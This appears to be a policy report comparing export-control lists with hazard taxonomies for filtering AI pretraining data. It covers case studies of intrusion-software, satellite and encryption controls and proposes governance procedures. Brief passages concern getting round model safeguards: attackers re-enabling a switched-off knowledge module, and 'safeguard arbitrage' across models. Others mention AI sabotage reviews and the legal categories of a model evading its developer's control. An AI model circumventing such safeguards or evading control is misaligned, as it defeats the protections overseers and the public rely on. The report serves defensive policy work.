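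**Catch-all clauses** cover items that are not on a list. Exporters typically need a licence for an unlisted item if they know, or the government has warned them, that the buyer may use it in a weapons programme. The Australia Group adopted such a clause in 2002, the missile regime in 2003 and the nuclear suppliers in 2004. These clauses depend on information about the buyer. There is no buyer when software sorts training text, so a developer can use a catch-all only after training, in its classifiers and access rules. The nearest equivalent before training is a list entry defined by activity.

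**Temporary listings** let officials act before they have settled the details. The US control on image-analysis software began in a holding category, where listings expire after a year unless the Bureau renews them, and the Bureau renewed this one more than once. The Australia Group used a different kind of provisional list. At first, its members had to control only five chemicals that could be made into weapons, while a longer "warning list" named others they could choose to control. In 1991 they agreed to control everything on the warning list. A developer can use a module as a provisional listing.

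Sunset dates make an entry lapse unless somebody renews it. Wassenaar has no general sunset rule, but it sometimes attaches a "validity note" to an entry when members had to change its wording before they could study the effects. Three entries had such notes in 2012. Officials can also put an end date on a suspension, but they can later move that date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended a one-year suspension by two months just before it ran out.

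A sunset date could be dangerous in a pretraining list. If an entry lapsed because nobody had time to review it, the next model would learn the subject in its core. The developer should instead put expiry dates on decisions to leave subjects off the list. Somebody would have to justify those omissions again before each training run, while existing entries would stay until somebody removed them.

Handbooks help people apply the wording of a control list. The US government publishes one for the Missile Technology Control Regime that explains what listed items look like, how they work and what else people use them for. For a hazard taxonomy, labelled documents from both sides of a boundary would similarly help the experts who check the labels and the software that learns from them.

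### Where the comparison fails

A government can amend an export-control list without anyone having to rebuild the products it covers. The UK's latest changes went before Parliament on 3 November 2026 and were due to take effect on 1 December, according to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). From that date, exporters must apply the new rules even to machines they built years earlier. The slow part of such an update is reaching a decision. An amended pretraining list, by contrast, helps only with the next model or a repair to an existing one, so the slow part is putting the decision into effect.

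Export-control lists and lists of knowledge to separate before training are more alike once a product has been sold or released, because adding a machine to a control list does not bring back the ones already sold. Deciding early therefore matters most for goods that a company is about to ship and for open-weight models.

Licensing officers judge one transaction at a time, so they can approve a fermenter for a vaccine factory and refuse the same machine to a suspected weapons programme. A pretraining filter applies a single decision to every future user. Keeping the hazardous knowledge in separate modules restores only some of the flexibility that licensing officers have.

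Export controls also exempt much of the text used to train language models. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, exempts technology in the public domain and basic scientific research, because it is meant to control what companies transfer to particular buyers. Pretraining data consist largely of published text, and data filtering offers protection by removing such text. A developer who copied the exemptions along with the control list would therefore filter out almost nothing.

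## Three export-control classifications that went wrong

A control list can fail through delay, but an entry can also describe the wrong things from the start, as happened with encryption, commercial satellites and software for breaking into computers. Officials had a real security concern in all three cases, but the controls they wrote harmed people they did not want to restrict.

### A definition of intrusion software that caught defenders

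In the early 2010s, several governments used commercial hacking tools to spy on their own citizens, and human rights groups pressed for export controls on the tools. Wolf (2016), who then headed export administration at the US Commerce Department, testified that a Wassenaar member other than the United States had proposed a control in 2012. The control targeted products like those of Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma (the maker of FinFisher) in Germany and Vupen in France. The members adopted it in December 2013.

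The control depended on a definition of "intrusion software" with two conditions:

1. Somebody specially designed or modified the program to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a computer's protective measures.
2. The program extracts or changes data, or it alters the normal course of another program so that it runs instructions from outside.

Wassenaar controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop such software. It did not control the intrusion software itself, because anyone with an infected phone could then have broken export law by forwarding an email.

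The definition describes what a program does but not who uses it or whether they have permission. A company that hires experts to attack its own network wants them to evade detection and run instructions supplied from outside, because a real attacker would. According to the comments Wolf summarised, the wording also covered products that repair infected computers and some that install security patches.

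The same definition did not cover some attacks. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that attackers can exploit many flaws without making a program run instructions supplied from outside. They also found the first part of the second condition broad enough to cover firewalls and antivirus products, which also extract data.

American officials did not notice the problem during the negotiations. The Commerce Department had shown the idea to a committee of industry volunteers, who did not object. Its staff became worried only when they began turning the agreement into a US regulation. They therefore published a draft for comment on 20 May 2015 instead of the usual final rule.

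The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export the items it covered to any country except Canada. These explicitly included products for testing a network's defences and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it did not know what effect the rule would have.

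It received 264 comments, nearly all negative. Companies explained their objections at a joint hearing of two congressional subcommittees in January 2016, recorded in the House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2016). Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described a flaw that a researcher in Poland had found while working for a Dutch company. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who fixed the flaw were in India. Under the 2013 wording, they would have needed several licences to discuss it, including some for conversations with foreign colleagues in the same American office.

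Symantec, a security company that held fewer than a dozen export licences, expected to need at least 1,000. Goodwin (2016), a Microsoft lawyer, estimated that Microsoft would need hundreds or thousands. Microsoft investigates more than 1,000 outside reports of possible flaws a year, and Goodwin thought each licence application would take 6 to 10 hours to prepare and about 30 days to approve. If every report needed one application, the paperwork would take three to five employees 6,000 to 10,000 hours a year. Microsoft could easily afford that, but the 30-day wait would do more damage because attackers could use the flaw in the meantime.

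These figures are forecasts by companies that opposed the rule. The clearest actual loss was a hacking contest in Japan, where researchers would have demonstrated new flaws. Its organisers cancelled it in 2015, blaming the difficulty of getting licences in Wassenaar countries.

Van Diepen (2016), a senior State Department official, defended the control, testifying that most other members had applied it for over a year "without apparent controversy". By then, 31 of the 41 members had adopted it. Mulholland replied that those countries had less vibrant technology industries to harm. Symantec offered another possible explanation, that governments interpreted the wording very differently, so some may have enforced it leniently.

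It is also hard to tell whether the control stopped the sales it targeted. Goodwin told the hearing that Italy had licensed Hacking Team, whose leaked emails showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan. But the Sudanese contract dated from 2012, before the control existed, so that sale is poor evidence that the control failed.

### Rewriting the control

The Commerce Department withdrew its draft in July 2015. Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016) quotes Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation to Wassenaar, as saying at the hearing that with what she now knew, "clearly we would have negotiated differently". The government's decision to renegotiate became public on 29 February 2016, according to Langevin's remarks to the House, *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls* (2016).

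In December 2017, the members agreed on three changes, which the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes. They changed the broad phrase about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which is closer to what an attacker does with a hacked computer. They exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also exempted products that only provide basic software updates.

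The definition of intrusion software stayed, although the United States had wanted to remove it. Ruohonen and Kimppa concluded that whether the control covered a particular exploit still depended on interpretation and circumstances.

The US rule of October 2021 added an exception that lets companies export these products to most countries without a licence. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the product on a computer system without the system owner's permission. It also excludes many foreign government users. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

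The Bureau expected 170 additional licence applications a year across the whole country, far fewer than Symantec alone had predicted in 2016. Only 50 would come from the new entries on intrusion software, and the rest from existing categories that the rule also changed. At 29.6 minutes per form and $30 an hour, the 170 applications would cost $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, according to the Federal Register (2022), but nobody offered another figure. The estimate covers only filling in forms, not deciding whether a product needs a licence, which probably accounts for most of the expense.

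The revised rule drew 12 comments, compared with 264 for the draft. One company still objected that exporters would have to check whether security researchers, including those who hunt for flaws for rewards, had links to a government. The Bureau kept that requirement to stop certain governments from obtaining the tools through intermediaries.

An AI developer could easily repeat the original mistake. If an entry covers "techniques for evading detection and running code on another computer", a classifier will also select defenders' reports, manuals for security testers and much of the writing on fixing flaws. The developer can copy the exemption for reports of flaws, because those documents often have a recognisable form. It can also test the definition on a sample of defenders' writing before training and count how much the classifier would remove.

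The permission-based part of the American solution belongs in access controls after training, because a training document does not show who will use it.

### Fifteen years of treating satellites as weapons

During the 1990s, the US government moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons, to the Commerce Department's more flexible list of dual-use goods. This made it easier for American companies to launch their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets.

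In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Loral helped review the accident and gave China some of the findings without a licence. Another manufacturer, Hughes, had helped investigate an earlier failure. The worry was that advice on making a rocket more reliable could also improve a missile. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million to settle theirs.

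In October 1998 Congress responded with a law that put commercial satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from 15 March 1999. Congress made two mistakes. It treated an ordinary television satellite, and even its minor components, much like a weapon, although European companies sold similar equipment. It also took away the president's power to move satellites off the munitions list, so officials who found an item harmless could not remove it without a new law.

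A European manufacturer began offering satellites without any American parts that needed a munitions licence, and China launched several of them. The classification therefore reduced American suppliers' sales without preventing China from getting satellites.

Estimates of the damage differ greatly. Ryan Zelnio wrote in The Space Review in 2006 that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing averaged 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. Supporters of reform often cited a fall from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. That comparison starts four years before the law took effect, so it includes losses that the law can't have caused.

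There are also estimates in dollars. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body that wanted the law changed, published one in 2012. The Air Force and the Commerce Department surveyed space companies in 2007, and the Commerce Department published another survey in 2014.

| Estimate | Years covered | Lost sales | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $21 billion | $1.9 billion |
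| Survey published in 2007 | 2003–2006 | $2.35 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Survey published in 2014 | 2009–2012 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $0.25 billion to $0.5 billion |

The trade body's yearly figure is three to eight times the surveys' figures. The surveys are probably the better guide to the law's own effect, because they are based on companies' reports of sales lost to export controls. They still depend on the judgement of companies that disliked the rules. A fall in market share has many other possible causes, including the collapse in telecommunications investment after 2000 and stronger European competitors. Customers order at most a few dozen large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can also change the percentages considerably.

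The law had a stronger security case than these losses suggest. It largely ended the launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets, and with them the kind of technical help that had caused the alarm. Nobody can say how much China would otherwise have learned. But Congress could have achieved this by restricting launches and technical help for China alone, without treating every satellite as a weapon.

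The Defense and State Departments reached a similar conclusion in April 2012, reporting that most communications satellites and less capable Earth-observation satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. In January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to move them, but kept the ban on exports to China. The new classification took effect on 10 November 2014, more than 15 years after the old one. The most sensitive satellites stayed on the munitions list.

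A developer who filters out all of virology because a small part of it is dangerous makes the same kind of error. Legitimate users may then switch to a competitor's model, which leaves the knowledge just as available and weakens the developer's influence over how people use it. The developer should also give someone the authority to narrow the list of filtered topics.

The trade losses are a poor guide to how much over-inclusion would harm an AI developer, because they came from the satellite market of that period. A developer can also measure the damage better, by running a paired test on small models. Nobody could observe the satellite industry of 1999 to 2009 without the law. If the subject is in a module, correcting the mistake may take days instead of 15 years.

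### Weak encryption that outlived its rule

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. American companies could export software more easily if it used short keys. The usual limits were 40 bits for the key that scrambled the messages and 512 bits for the numbers two computers used to agree on that key.

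Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker of the 1990s to try them all. A 128-bit key, which American customers could use at home, has 2⁸⁸ times as many, or about 3 × 10²⁶. (The 512-bit numbers are longer because attackers have faster ways to break them than trying every possibility.)

Companies therefore made a strong version of their software for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. A website had to work with both, so the designers of SSL, the system that protects web connections, included weak "export" options alongside strong ones. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian traces these options through the second and third versions of SSL, from 1995 and 1996, to its successor TLS in 1999.

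The United States removed most of the restrictions in January 2000. Ruohonen and Kimppa attribute the change partly to the growth of the internet and international trade, which made encryption increasingly difficult to control. They also mention the EU's decision that year to drop its controls on trade between its members.

The weak export options stayed in the software after the rule ended. Removing them might have cut off customers with old browsers, and keeping them seemed harmless because modern browsers and websites would use a strong option. The 2006 version of TLS prohibited the export options, but many servers still accepted older versions.

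In 2015, researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these leftovers. In both, an attacker who could intercept traffic between a browser and a website changed the browser's request for a secure connection so that the website used export-grade encryption. The browser had not asked for this and should have refused. In FREAK, programming errors made several common browsers accept the short key. In Logjam, the fault was in TLS itself, which gave the browser no reliable way to tell that somebody had changed its request.

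The attacker then had to break the 512-bit encryption, and doing so had become cheap. For FREAK, breaking one website's key cost about $100 in rented computing, and some servers used the same key for a long time. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains how Logjam exploited a similar habit. Many websites relied on the same published 512-bit number, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and reuse it against all of them.

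The preparation took the researchers about a week, or 10,080 minutes, and each connection then took about one more minute. For n connections, the average time is

10,080 ÷ n + 1 minutes

Spread over 10,000 connections, this comes to about two minutes each. Sharing one number had made little difference while that number was too hard to break, but by 2015 the sharing exposed a large part of the web at once.

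In March 2015, a scan by the University of Michigan found that about 37% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were open to FREAK. For Logjam, 8.4% of the million most popular sites with secure connections were vulnerable. The original version of *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number, which let the researchers break into connections to 7% of the top million sites. (The figures agree, since 82% of 8.4% is 6.9%.)

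These percentages measure how many servers were exposed. Nobody knows how many people were attacked. Browser makers and website owners removed the weak options quickly once they learned of the danger, but by then the weakness had survived for 15 years after the government relaxed the rule.

Adrian argues that the export rules weakened the design of internet security so badly that they harmed people using modern encryption. The rules created the weak options, but they don't explain why so many companies left them switched on after 2000, or the programming errors behind FREAK. The original policy may also have succeeded on its own terms, since short keys probably helped American agencies read some foreign messages in the 1990s. The value of that intelligence is secret, so nobody outside government can weigh it against the later damage.

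This case is the closest of the three to a hazard taxonomy used in pretraining, because the classification became part of the product. Changing the rule in 2000 didn't alter software already in use, just as changing a hazard list doesn't alter a model already trained with it. Other developers may also build on a filtered model, or reuse its filtered training data, and inherit gaps they don't know about. A hospital could adapt such a model and find it unexpectedly poor at one branch of virology, long after the original developer had decided that the subject was safe. Keeping a copy of the list with every model and dataset would at least let later users find the cause.

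Logjam also suggests a precaution for models with removable modules. The attack worked because the same software supported both strong and weak encryption, and an outsider could change which one it used. If a developer only switches off the virology module in its public model, an attacker may look for a way to switch it back on. Deleting the module from the public version removes that possibility.

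The comparison is weaker for harm and repair. Weak encryption let attackers read other people's messages, while a model that lacks a subject mostly gives poor answers about it. Website owners could turn off the export options by changing a setting. A developer can similarly turn off a module, but no setting removes a subject from the core once the core has been trained on it.

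## Who should decide, what to publish and when to reopen the list

The officials who drafted the intrusion-software control heard from defenders too late. After 1999, no official could take a harmless satellite off the munitions list. An AI developer can avoid both problems by deciding in advance who may add a subject, who may remove one and when the list closes.

### A procedure for one training run

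The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, suggests a useful division of responsibility. The executives who run research and products manage the risks their models create, another executive with no such role monitors them, and a board committee or similar body oversees the whole process.

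The monitoring executive should make the final decision on a hazard taxonomy, because the head of research bears the delay and expense of a longer list, while most of the harm from an omission falls on people outside the company. The intervals below are suggestions, counted back from the start of pretraining.

1. **Sixteen weeks before: proposals.** Anyone in the company can propose a subject, and so can outside scientists, who are often the first to recognise a hazard. Subjects left off the previous list come up again automatically.
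2. **Twelve weeks before: drafting and tests.** Each proposal gets an owner, who writes its boundary, collects labelled examples and runs the paired test on small models.
3. **Six weeks before: decision.** A panel of hazard specialists, data engineers and people who need the knowledge for legitimate work recommends leaving the subject in the core, giving it a module or dropping it. The monitoring executive decides.
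4. **Three weeks before: closing date.** After this, only the monitoring executive can change the list, and only for an urgent hazard.
5. **Start of the run.** The developer stores the final list with the filtering software, the removed text and the reasons for every decision, including decisions to leave subjects off.

The closing date can be this late because sorting the text is quick. EleutherAI took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips to filter the data for its models, which trained on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take about four weeks on the same chips, or about a day on 2,000 chips. Writing and testing definitions takes longer, so a subject proposed in the last few weeks will probably go on the list untested.

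Vetoes should favour choices that the developer can undo. A hazard specialist could veto leaving a subject in the core, and a representative of legitimate users could veto dropping it from every version. If both object, the subject goes into a module. A developer without modules can filter the text out of the training data but keep a copy, and later train a separate version for vetted users. To prevent careless vetoes, the specialist should have to describe the hazard as testable tasks. The monitoring executive could overrule a veto only by giving written reasons to the board committee.

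### When to reopen the list

Four kinds of event should make a developer reconsider its list. What it can still do depends on how far training has gone.

| Trigger | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation finds unexpected skill | Run the paired test and list the subject | Hold back the remaining text on it, or restart | Switch off its module, or attempt a repair and restrict access |
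| Scientists warn of a new hazard | Add an entry that also covers the papers explaining the warning | Hold back the remaining text on the underlying science | Add classifier rules and monitor searches on the subject |
| Somebody misuses a model, or a safeguard fails | Extend the boundary to what the person was looking for | Hold back the remaining text and plan tighter access | Suspend the access involved, then consider a repair |
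| A law changes | Compare the list with the new legal categories | Hold back text if the law requires it, and prepare access limits | Change who may use which version |

A developer can fully correct its list only before training starts. The token-filtering experiment showed that filtering works much less well when it begins partway through. Restarting avoids this but wastes the money already spent, which on a $500 million run is about $50 million after a tenth of the training and $400 million after four-fifths. A developer using GRAM could build in a spare module for a hazard that emerges during the run, but nobody has tested this, and the core would keep whatever it had already learned about the hazard.

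After training, every trigger should also lead to a change in the list for the next model. None of the responses in the last column affects open weights that people have already downloaded.

A trigger for reopening the list works only if somebody notices it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The discovery led the company to change its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If a developer leaves a subject in the core because a classifier guards it, that reason no longer holds when the classifier fails. The record of each decision should therefore name the safeguard the decision relies on, and somebody should test that safeguard on a fixed schedule.

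The Code of Practice already has similar triggers for a company's safety framework. A company that follows the Code must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if its safeguards weaken, its models change materially, or a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risk is unacceptable. Incidents involving similar models from other companies also count. The assessment covers only the next 12 months, which is too short for a pretraining list that may have to last 29 months or more.

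### The categories in three legal texts

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act copies California's risk categories almost word for word. The table compares the two laws with the relevant part of the EU Code. The texts come from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

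| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making them much easier for malicious people | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattack | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by human attackers | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
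| Harmful manipulation | Covered | Not covered |
| Other risks | Companies must look for more, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model |
| Scale of harm | Significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |

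For a hazard taxonomy, the EU and American categories differ most on cybersecurity. If a criminal uses a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack, the EU category can cover the model's help, but the American one probably does not. A developer who copied the American wording would therefore miss one of the main reasons for separating exploit development.

Both American laws also exclude risks from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Like the public-domain exemption in export controls, this exclusion makes sense in law, but a filter that followed it would have little to remove.

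None of the three texts explicitly requires a developer to decide before pretraining which subjects to separate, though the EU Code comes closest. A company that follows the Code may proceed with developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must act if they are likely to become unacceptable soon. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. A company that expects its next model to reach a dangerous level in virology would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring the subject before training. But the Code requires a full risk assessment only before release, and it mentions filtering training data only as one example of a safeguard. It suggests filtering out text that might teach a model bad habits, such as hiding its reasoning.

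Some legal duties can begin before training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ computational operations, which can happen before training starts. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. New York will require a large developer to file a statement before developing a frontier model. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its training data.

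California and New York require large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a developer that includes the procedure for its pretraining list in its framework is legally bound to follow it. In New York, a violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. This gives outsiders some assurance that the company will follow the procedure even when a deadline is near, but it could also discourage companies from promising anything specific.

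Updates to these laws would not necessarily keep a hazard list current. California's technology department must recommend changes each year to the definitions of the models and developers covered, but this duty does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's annual reports, which start in 2028, can recommend changes to any part of its law.

### Company, shared and government lists

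A company can change its own list quickly and knows its data best, but its interests differ from the public's. Separate lists also leave gaps between models. Marshall and colleagues warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which somebody gets from one model what another withholds. In their tests, almost every restricted prompt was answered by at least one model. They propose BioTIER as a minimum that developers could adopt independently.

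A shared list closes those gaps, but any hazardous subject it omits is left unseparated in every model that relies on it. Suppose three developers each have an independent 20% chance of overlooking a subject.

| How the developers make their lists | At least one model learns the subject | All three models learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own list | 1 − 0.8³ = 49% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| All use one shared list | 20% | 20% |
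| Each drafts a list, then all adopt every subject on any of them | 0.8% | 0.8% |

One shared list is safer than separate lists against an attacker who needs only one model. But if the shared list omits a subject, developers have no competitor's list to check it against. The best way to guard against such an attacker and catch omissions is for developers to draft their lists separately and then combine them.

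The real advantage is smaller because developers read the same papers and consult many of the same experts, so they tend to overlook the same subjects. Combining lists also combines their mistaken inclusions. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly listing a harmless subject, the combined list has a 27% chance of including it. Developers can limit the harm from these mistakes by giving a subject a module when only one of them listed it, and dropping a subject only when they agree.

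Governments can contribute warnings based on secret intelligence, and they can require developers who would not join a voluntary scheme to separate a minimum list of subjects. Without that requirement, an attacker can use a model from a developer who stayed out, though a national law may not reach that developer either. Official lists change slowly, as export controls show, and a government with full control over the list could use it to remove political subjects from every model. Governments should therefore be able to add only weapons-related subjects to the common minimum, while developers stay free to add others without waiting for approval.

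### What to publish

If the list is secret, virologists and biosecurity experts can't point out bad boundaries or missing subjects, and the public can't tell whether it has expanded from weapons to embarrassing or politically sensitive topics. But publishing a detailed list would show attackers which techniques experts consider most dangerous. Publishing a collection of labelled documents would be worse, because good text is the scarcest thing an attacker needs to restore filtered knowledge to a model.

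EleutherAI avoided much of this conflict by filtering proxy knowledge. WMDP's questions are fairly harmless in themselves, so the team could publish the six topics with sample questions, along with its code, data and models. This lets other researchers check the filter and repeat the attacks on it. Even so, WMDP requires registration to download the papers that defined the hazardous topics.

A commercial developer can publish its method by running its filter on a harmless subject and releasing the results. This would show whether the method works, but not whether the real list has the right boundaries. For the real list, the developer could reasonably publish each category's name, general boundary, destination and review date, with a summary of its test results. Keywords, labelled documents, classifier thresholds and the tasks used to test dangerous skills should stay confidential. If a category's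 name would itself reveal a new hazard, the developer can publish the number of confidential entries and show the entries to an outside reviewer.

SB 53 has a useful rule for the confidential part of a hazard taxonomy. A company may redact its safety documents for reasons such as protecting public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full version for five years. A developer should keep the unredacted taxonomy for at least as long as people use any model trained with it.

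### What an outside reviewer can check

METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 using a version of Anthropic's report that included five nonpublic passages. In a separate review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. METR later updated that review in anticipation of changes to the public report. An outside reviewer can therefore get a company to correct its argument without having the power to veto a decision.

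Those reviews concerned sabotage and automated research, but a reviewer of a hazard taxonomy would also depend on what the developer was willing to show. The confidential part might reveal a weakness that the public summary omits. With enough access, the reviewer could compare the summary with the full list, confirm that the list existed before the run, check how the software sorted a random sample of the training data, and repeat some paired tests. Even full access would not prove that the list is complete, because the reviewer may overlook the same hazard as the developer. To reduce that chance, the reviewer should write a list of hazards before seeing the developer's.

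Readers also need to know whether the confidential part would change their opinion. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A reviewer could publish the same kind of statement about a hazard taxonomy without revealing any confidential entries.

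### A template for recording a category

The developer should fill in one record for each subject it considers, including those it leaves in the core. The example and its test results are invented.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | A short name, the version and the date of the last change | Building self-reproducing cells, version 2, 4 January 2027 |
| Boundary | What the category includes and excludes, with labelled documents from both sides | Includes methods for building such cells from non-living parts. Excludes mirror-image proteins for drugs, and policy debate |
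| Reason | The harm, who might cause it, and the evidence | Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems |
| Test result | Scores with and without the text, on hazardous tasks and neighbouring subjects, and again with web search | Hazardous tasks: 40% unfiltered, 15% filtered, 30% filtered with search. Ordinary biochemistry: no clear change |
| Destination | Core, module or dropped, and who may use it | Module, off by default and on for approved biosafety researchers |
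| Safeguards relied on | Any classifier, monitoring or access rule that the decision depends on, and when somebody last tested it | Monitoring of searches, tested December 2026 |
| Owner | The person responsible for the entry, and who approved it | Head of biosecurity. Approved by the chief risk officer |
| Objections | Vetoes, disagreements and the replies to them | One reviewer wanted the text dropped. The panel kept it for defensive research |
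| Review date | A fixed date, and the events that would bring it forward | 1 June 2027, or earlier after a new scientific warning or a failed safeguard test |
| Public version | What the developer will publish, what it will withhold and why | Publish the name, boundary and destination. Withhold the test tasks and labelled documents, which could guide an attacker |
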